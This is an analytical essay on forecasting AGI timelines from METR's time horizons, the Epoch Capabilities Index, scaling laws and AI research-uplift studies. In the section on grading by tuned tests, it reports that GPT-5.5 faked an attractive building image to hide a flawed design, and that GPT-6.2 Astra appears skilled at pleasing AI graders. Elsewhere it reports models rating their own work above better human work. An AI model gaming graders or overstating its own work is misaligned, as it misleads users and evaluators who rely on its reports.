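METR's method treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from one or two attempts or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For METR's latest figure of 27 hours, that gives a range of 12 to 62 hours.

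The growth rate stays the same because it depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the line moves up without getting steeper. An error changes the doubling time only if it is proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones, or smaller. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. If it did, correcting the error would raise the latest models' horizons more than the early ones', so the true growth would be faster than the published figure.

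METR also leaves out failed human attempts when estimating how long tasks take. People who give up would often have needed longer than those who finish, so this makes tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. By comparison, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting error in March, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress at the current pace.

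A deeper problem is that human time may not be a good measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs much less improvement to do 30-minute tasks than it then needs to do five-hour tasks, though its horizon grows tenfold each time. This may explain some of the growth in 2023 and 2024, when leading models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range, but not the growth since early 2025, when horizons have been in a range where difficulty does rise roughly with the logarithm of human time.

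None of this shows what shape the curve will have in future. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted better than either a straight line or a curve that speeds up toward infinity. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to the larger January data set. They matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Better measurements of past models might not help, because a gentle acceleration and a steady exponential can look the same for years.

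### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Although capability and difficulty are defined in terms of each other, both can be estimated from the scores without thousands of models and benchmarks. It is enough that models overlap on some of the same tests, because then only certain values of *C* and *D* fit all the scores at once.

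Suppose *α* is 0.2 for two benchmarks. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and has never taken the hard one. A newer model scores 90% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. By the formula, the newer model is 11 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and so 11 points above the old model. The hard benchmark must therefore be 11 points harder than the easy one, and the old model would score about 10% on it. Epoch AI can link successive generations of benchmarks this way, so the index can keep rising after each test saturates.

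The same arithmetic shows why saturated tests are of little use. With these numbers, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 points of capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.5. A few faulty questions could easily shift a score near the top by one percentage point. The index therefore depends on a steady supply of new benchmarks that are hard but not impossible.

Only the difference between *C* and *D* appears in the formula, so adding 100 to every *C* and every *D* would not change the result. Epoch AI therefore set the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025). No score on the index corresponds to human ability.

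Since late 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reports a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months, but Fable 5.2 came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts the two models at the top of the index.

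The two measures agree fairly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. Todd used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, not far above the 27 hours METR measured.

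This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, and the conversion rule comes from METR's data. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress clearly accelerated around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. If so, both trends could overstate how fast AI is improving at other work, even if they match closely.

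### From 27 hours to a work year

Turning METR's trend into a date takes one line of arithmetic:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A work month of 167 hours is 6.2 times the current 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about nine months. A work year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the current figure, or 6.2 doublings. The table gives the dates, counted from November 2026, at the current pace and the older one.

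| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 9 months, fall 2027 | 18 months, mid-2028 |
| Half a work year (1,000 hours) | 19 months, mid-2028 | 36 months, late 2029 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 22 months, fall 2028 | 43 months, mid-2030 |
| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 42 months, spring 2030 | 81 months, summer 2033 |

If the current horizon of 27 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, all the dates in the fast column move by only about four months, and those in the slow column by about eight.

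The shape of the curve matters more, especially for distant targets. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work year in 17 months, instead of 22 with a constant doubling time, and a forty-year career in 25 months instead of 42. After 36 months, the formula gives an infinite horizon. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon reaches a work year in 29 months and a forty-year career in 72. The AI Futures Project bases its own forecasts on the AI Futures Model, which allows for this kind of acceleration.

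The dates also depend on how reliably a model must succeed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that a software engineer's job may include overseeing projects that last months or years. When METR measured Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, its 50% horizon was about 16 hours and its 80% horizon about four. If that ratio holds, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays every date in the table by two doublings, or about seven months at the current pace.

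Many jobs require a success rate above 80%. In a simple model where an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. A 27-hour horizon at 50% success would then be 23 minutes at 99%. Current tests have too few tasks to check this directly. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, more than its entire January set contained. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar so far.

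The dates in the first and last rows of the table are the furthest apart because those rows use different targets. With the same doubling time of 3.6 months, AGI arrives in 2027 if it requires a work-month horizon and in 2030 if it requires a career-length one.

Reasonable arguments support quite different targets. Second Thoughts points out that most jobs require little planning beyond a month, so AI that could do any month-long remote task could automate much of the economy. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that horizons of about six months would let AI companies do their own research about twice as fast, after which the trend would bend upward. Someone who thinks AGI should be able to run a company or pursue a research program would want a horizon of at least several years.

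More data could narrow the range of doubling times, but it can't settle which of these people is using the word AGI correctly. If a forecaster defines AGI by the jobs it can do, the horizon those jobs require is partly a factual question. The best evidence would come from watching AI do the jobs, which would be too late to help with the forecast. The calculation also assumes that a trend measured mostly on software tasks applies to work in general.

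Even so, the calculation is a useful check on other forecasts. Anyone who thinks AI won't manage month-long software projects before 2035 has to explain why a trend that has held or sped up since 2019 will slow sharply within the next year or two. Companies could run short of money or chips, for instance.

### What scaling laws can and can't predict

Companies can predict at least one property of a new model with some precision before they train it. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its training loss measures how badly it does. The regular fall in these errors as companies add computing power, *C*, follows a simple formula:

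*L* = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*E* is the error that would remain no matter how large the model is, because no one can fully predict what a writer will say next. The other two constants come from experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted a version without *E* and found that *b* was about 0.05. At that value, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%.

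OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, though, and people care more about what a model can do. An 11% fall might come with a new ability to do arithmetic or with slightly better guesses about punctuation. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems. But on a test of whether models can judge a past bet by its odds rather than its outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend.

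Cases like this led to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did much better. If abilities really appear without warning, extrapolating from today's models could miss the ones that matter for AGI.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. That rises to 11% at 80% accuracy per digit, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.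 Schaeffer and colleagues found that many jumps disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers.

A forecaster who tracks partial success can often anticipate an ability, and doing so would help prevent mistakes like Todd's misjudgment of how scores grow from a low base. But users usually need the whole answer to be right, so usefulness does jump even when the underlying improvement is smooth. Someone also has to find the right partial measure in advance, which is easy for adding numbers, but nobody knows what 60% of the way to an original scientific idea would look like.

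Scaling laws also can't give a date without a forecast of spending. *METR Time Horizons* cites research that the computing power used for training has grown three- to fourfold a year, and argues that this growth can't last much beyond 2030 because the cost would reach trillions of dollars. The original laws also describe only the stage of training in which models learn to predict text, and they did not predict how much reinforcement learning would improve models from 2024 onward.

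### Biological anchors

Before time horizons were measured, the best-known attempt to calculate a date for transformative AI was Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Since no such AI existed to measure, she used several quantities from biology as reference points for how much computation training it would take, then estimated when a company could afford that much.

Cotra's smallest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, that is 10²⁴ operations. The largest was the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which assumed an artificial network about as powerful as the brain. For these, the longer the AI had to act before finding out whether it had done well, the more computation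 each lesson would take. That time could range from seconds to years, so Cotra, too, had to decide how long a task her AI must learn to do.

She then projected the price of computing, how much companies would be willing to spend, and how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was roughly the combined weight of the anchors whose computation a company could afford by then, which gave a median of 2050.

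The smallest and largest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If training computation kept growing about 3.5-fold a year, the choice of anchor could move the date by about three decades. GPT-4 has since provided some evidence against the smallest anchor. Outside estimates put its training well above that anchor's 10²⁴ operations, yet few people would say that it transformed the economy. Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5%.

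Her method has one advantage over a line through benchmark scores, because it includes a reason why progress should happen and why it could slow if the money ran out. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s.

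## Whether benchmark scores measure distance to AGI

The dates calculated from METR's trend depend on the assumption that a model that gets better at METR's tasks is also getting better at work in general. But a model's score can also rise because of something particular to the test, just as a learner driver who practices only on the examiner's usual route may pass sooner without driving any better elsewhere.

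Even a good test ranks models without showing how far apart they are or how far they are from AGI. *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally matters more than any later improvement.

### Test answers in the training data

Language models are trained on text from the internet, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it may lead a model to reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out.

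In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues measured how much memorization inflates scores on GSM8K, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems. They commissioned about a thousand new problems in the same style. A model that had learned arithmetic should score about the same on both sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that could more easily reproduce the text of the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop, so memorized answers don't explain their high scores.

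METR's tasks may also be contaminated. The HCAST collection supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's 2025 study, and METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin was able to check 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in the study. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

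Even if a solution is public, a model may not have memorized it. Contamination would distort the growth rate only if it helped newer models more than older ones. That is plausible, since newer models have had more chances to train on the published solutions, but Witkin's figures can't show whether it happened.

Test makers can keep models from memorizing a benchmark's answers by keeping its questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports record scores only on unpublished tasks. Unsolved problems are even safer, because they have no known answer to memorize.

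### Tuning models for a known test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen even when nobody cheats. For example, a company that wants a high score on a coding test can train its model on thousands of similar exercises, and the model may improve much more at the test than at other programming.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

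Choosing the best of many results raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. If the scores of 27 identical versions vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points above their true level on average. Meta's versions also differed from each other. The one it entered publicly, which it had tuned for conversation, ranked second on the leaderboard, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

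Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the leaderboard's contests. In their experiments, training on even a limited amount of this data improved a model's results on similar questions by up to 112%. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study and said that any company could submit several versions.

Companies can also tune models, deliberately or not, to please automatic graders. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and its human graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when AI judges were tried instead, they scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, though they ranked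 the models correctly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and a grader had to open the 3D file to notice that the model's design was flawed.

User reports suggest that the problem persists in newer models. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, and seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. He describes the feedback as mostly negative, although the model is near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are impressions rather than measurements, but we would expect them from Goodhart's law.

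### Tasks that a computer can mark

Even if test questions stayed secret and developers trained their models honestly, the choice of tasks would still be a problem. Benchmark makers who have to mark thousands of attempts cheaply will choose tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. Lee points out that much real work is not so well defined or self-contained.

METR itself listed several such differences in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A computer scores all the tasks, and none involves working with or against anyone else. Few tasks limit the resources a model can use or punish a single mistake, and the setting usually stays the same unless the model changes it.

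They also gave most of the tasks a "messiness" score based on 16 features of this kind. On the messier half, no model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to real work. But Kwa and colleagues also found that, although models scored lower on the messier tasks, they had been improving at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner ones. However, even the messier tasks were ones a computer could mark.

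Work that passes an automatic check may still be unusable. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a bug in a real software project by running the project's tests on the model's fix. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the people who maintain such projects rejected half of the fixes that passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

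Reinforcement learning also improves checkable work fastest, so a forecaster who uses benchmarks to predict progress in all work is likely to overestimate it.

### Criticism of METR's human testers

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. Witkin's most serious objection is that nobody can estimate how long software engineers in general need by timing three people from one professional network. HCAST's 140 testers came mainly through the professional contacts of METR's staff, and the 2025 study used 286 of their successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task.

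He also objects that METR paid the testers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. If they did work slowly, the tasks look longer than they are and all the models' time horizons are too high.

It isn't obvious that the pay encouraged people to be slow, because the bonuses Witkin describes also rewarded speed. A tester who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest tester received the full rate multiplied by that average. At $80 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, a tester would earn $80 for taking an extra hour but $320 for being fastest.

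The small, unusual sample is a better reason for doubt, but mainly about the length of the horizons. As ErnestScribbler's analysis showed, an error that affects all tasks in the same proportion leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced some of the tasks and enlarged the set, and the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. This is only a partial check, because METR reused the old results for models from before 2023.

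### Work graded by people

In November 2026 METR published results on tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

However, the designs have improved. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Apparently a design can reach the bar and still not be one METR would use. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

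Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. Hong reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is another reason not to rely on AI judges. The best result came from two Claude models, which reached the standard of a contractor in analyzing a data center.

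Other tests of professional work rank the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, though they found it bad at software engineering. In OpenAI's own results, it scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Even when tests use realistic work, the ranking can depend on which work they include.

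Low scores on realistic tests can also make AI seem further from doing a job than it is. AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would take weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. Suppose each task had twenty independent requirements. A model that met each one 84% of the time would complete 3% of the tasks. Raising that rate by 13 points, to 97%, would raise the share of tasks completed to 54%.

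### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

AI companies can also record how often their own staff's requests to AI succeed. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used such figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the well-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do. He calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates of this task length based on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also found that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

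OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) to show how much AI speeds up its research. The publication gives agents' success rates on research tasks they did on their own, with the tasks grouped by how long OpenAI estimates a person would need. The last two rows of the table below come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, with each group placed at the geometric midpoint of its time range.

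| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's current trend of 3.6 months but faster than its older one of seven months. The 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam's conclusion about slow growth therefore depends largely on his choice of an 80% success rate. The 80% figures in the table are also less certain than the 50% ones, because they require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since he used more detailed data and adjusted the result upward.

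He made this adjustment because some requests are ambiguous or impossible, and others fail because of faulty tools. Such failures severely affect an 80% horizon, because if one request in five fails this way, even a perfect model can't succeed on more than 80% of requests, however short the tasks are.

Part of the gap in task length may also come from whose times each estimate reflects. METR's testers were generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the task's area might finish up to ten times faster. At a 50% success rate, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers, most of that gap could disappear. That difference in expertise would not fully explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps at an 80% success rate.

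Naam's benchmark figure is converted from index scores, but it is reasonable. Multiplying his 16 minutes by 33 gives an 80% horizon of about nine hours. METR measured only about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model. If the latest models' 80% horizon is also about a quarter of their 50% horizon, it is now nearly seven hours.

OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give to AI, and the company warns that those tasks may have changed as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If researchers hand over harder work every month, the success rate can stay level while the models get much better. The rate overstates the models' ability if researchers keep difficult work for themselves. Google's data cover only one period, so the claim that the gap is growing relies on OpenAI's data alone.

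In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, agents' success rates don't divide neatly by whether a computer can check the task. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but only 35% of requests to launch them and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may reflect how long the tasks were. Even so, agents failed at most of the requests to write code, although benchmarks cover coding better than almost any other kind of work.

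### Evidence that scores reflect real ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number that can predict its scores on many different tests. The index also roughly predicts METR's horizons. This is good evidence that the tests have something in common, because a model's rank would vary widely from one benchmark to another if scores depended mainly on leaked answers and tuning for particular tests. But the common factor might be skill at well-defined, checkable tasks, which would explain how two models can tie on the index and be 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work.

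Mathematics provides better evidence. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of that benchmark. People could dismiss early high scores as a talent for exam questions, but AI has since proved famous conjectures that no one had been able to prove, so the models could not have found the proofs in their training data. At least in mathematics, rising test scores were an early sign of a real ability. But a computer can check a proof, so this success is weaker evidence about work that has no such check.

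Skeptics have also seen AI pass tests that they considered more meaningful than ordinary benchmarks. ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, using unfamiliar puzzles so that memorized knowledge helps little. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the newest test, a set of games where the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In the spring, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions.

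ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could finish the games. But Astra used on average 52% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, which comes from about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game's objects and rules. When the testers let it write programs, it built tools such as a maze solver and checked its predictions against what happened. Memorized answers can't explain this, because Astra was working out how each game behaved.

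The same experiment shows how much a score can depend on test conditions:

| Reasoning effort | Standard conditions (only written notes kept) | Hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, changing how the software carried information from one move to the next raised the score by 80 points, with the same model playing the same kind of games. A reader could conclude from the left column alone that the test was far from solved, or from the right column alone that it was finished. ARC Prize now reports both sets of scores. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and under those conditions ARC-AGI-3 was still unsolved in September 2026.

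Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, notes that Astra was third at the time in a broader ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. When AI passes a test that skeptics took seriously, they lose one reason to think AGI is far away, but nobody knows how many other abilities are still missing.

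### What a forecaster can infer from a rising score

A rising score on secret questions is good evidence that models have become better at similar tasks with checkable answers. It is weaker evidence about other work, but still some evidence, because results graded by people have also been rising. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects that the best AI system completed at a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. In GDPval, a 2025 test, experts compared work by AI and people without knowing which was which. OpenAI's models went from winning about 10% of these comparisons to 35% in a year, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The models did best when the instructions contained all the information they needed.

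These results suggest that AI usually improves at other work when it improves on benchmarks, but not necessarily at the same speed. If AI's horizons on real work are 12 times shorter than on METR's tasks but have the same doubling time of 3.6 months, AI will reach any given task length about 13 months later on real work. If those horizons also double more slowly, every five months as OpenAI's data loosely suggest, the delay grows with task length. AI would then reach a work-month horizon in the spring of 2029 instead of the fall of 2027.

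To find out which of these is happening, researchers would have to give successive models the same hard-to-check tasks for several years and pay people to grade the results consistently. Without those results, a forecaster can extend the trend for checkable work but has to guess how far other work lags behind. If AGI is defined as a system that can do nearly all desk work, that guess may affect the forecast date more than anything in the benchmark data.

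## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

A date calculated from a past trend will be too late if progress later speeds up. AI could cause this speedup, because it can help with AI research. At METR's current doubling time, models would need 22 months to get from a 27-hour time horizon to a work year. If AI made research twice as fast as it is today, they would need 11 months, and fewer if research kept accelerating. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

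The current trend in AI progress already includes whatever help AI gives researchers today, so only further speedups would make AGI or superintelligence arrive earlier than the trend implies. A forecaster needs to know how large the speedup is now and how fast it is growing.

In this field, uplift means the factor by which AI speeds up work, and it can differ between a single task, a researcher and a whole company. If AI makes coding four times as fast, and coding takes up half of a researcher's 40-hour week, the same week's work takes 25 hours, with 5 for coding and 20 for everything else. The researcher's uplift is therefore 1.6. The company's progress probably speeds up by less than that, because research also depends on computing power for experiments and training, which faster coding doesn't supply.

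### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

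Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. Because they defined the tasks before the flip, writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces couldn't make them seem more productive, as it can in studies that count output. They earned $150 an hour, and most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

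| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time.

The programmers' forecasts were otherwise sensible. Tasks they expected to take a long time usually did, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after many hours of using it. A programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken under the other condition. Programmers therefore lack the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. When they could use AI, they spent less of their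 time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be easy to mistake for working faster.

Becker and colleagues do not conclude that AI slowed down programmers in general. The programmers in their study knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The same tools could have made someone starting a small project from scratch much faster.

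Today's models are far better, so the slowdown is of little use for judging them. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because inexperience with the work did not cause it. The machine learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier companies, were further off than the programmers. The trial shows that people can use a tool for months without noticing whether it saves them time, but one small trial can't show that they always overestimate AI's help by this much.

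### Why the trial was hard to repeat

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). When they could use AI, the 10 programmers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), so they were about 1.2 times as fast. The 47 new programmers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more), so they were about 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

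METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because by then many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some would not join the trial, which now paid only $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another didn't finish any of the tasks he had to do without AI.

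An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Ten tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI makes eight of them 1.1 times as fast and the other two ten times as fast. AI speeds up the whole set by a factor of 1.34. If the programmer leaves the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured speedup is only 1.1.

Randomized trials are the most reliable way to measure uplift, but they get harder to run as AI gets more useful. METR has also tried easier methods, with less consistent results. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers could be right, since people use AI for many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

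METR (2026) also had a language model estimate how long tasks in 5,305 records of seven staff members working with a coding agent would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. These estimates cover only work for which the staff had chosen to use AI.

Companies can also measure how much code their staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies an uplift of more than 2 for Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but in the first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for the same amount of expected work, even though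 they took longer. According to The Decoder, Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median answer was that their output had risen fourfold, and the company thought the real number was a bit lower. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

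### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Surveys and trials measure how much faster people work with AI, but forecasters would rather know how much faster the models improve, and only the AI companies have the data to show that. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to investigate this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and included about fifteen interviews. The staff also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents.

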